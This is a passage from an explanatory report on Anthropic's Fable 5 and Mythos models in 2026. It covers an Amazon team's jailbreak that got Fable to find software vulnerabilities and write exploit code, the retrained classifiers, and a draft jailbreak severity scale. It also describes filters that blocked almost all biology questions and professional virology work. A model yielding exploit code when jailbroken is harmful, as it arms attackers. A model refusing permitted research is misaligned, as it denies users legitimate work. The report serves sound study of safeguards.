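A second report came from researchers at Amazon, who got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* links the order to warnings about Amazon's findings. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the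 order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The announcement gives no figures for the extra false positives or for how well the classifier handles variations on the technique. Readers would need both to tell whether the retraining improved the filter in general or mainly trained it to recognise one attack.

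### The safety margin

Anthropic's argument depends on what it calls a safety margin. The filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. The company made this margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. Ziegler had wanted a similar margin for the injury classifier.

A wide margin inconveniences honest users. Fable launched with filters that blocked almost every biology question. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted outside experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches to the less capable model by about 85%. Fable still switched to that model for professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic checked that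 the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the old protection remains.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The Amazon case also showed that companies and governments had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. In its draft, Anthropic adds up scores for four properties:

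- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the total if the formula underestimates a danger, but they can't lower it.

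Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw when no other tool could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure the harm a jailbreak adds, but it makes the scale a poor measure of the filter, because a failure can become less serious when a competitor releases a stronger model.

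Discoverability can also change suddenly. A technique scores zero on discoverability while a trusted tester keeps it secret, then gets the full score once somebody publishes it. Reviewers therefore have to update severity levels when discoverability changes.

The scale could still improve the tests of successive filters. Cunningham and colleagues counted every high-risk vulnerability equally, and Redwood had only forty ratings, all from one researcher, to judge whether its remaining failures were becoming milder. If independent reviewers rated each successful attack, a company could show whether its filters were preventing the worst failures or only reducing the total number.

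### The pause in general releases

In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again one model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is to last until its filters against misuse improve. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the training of its next model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 behind very broad filters and refined them while people were using the model, but it now has to improve its filters before it releases the next models.
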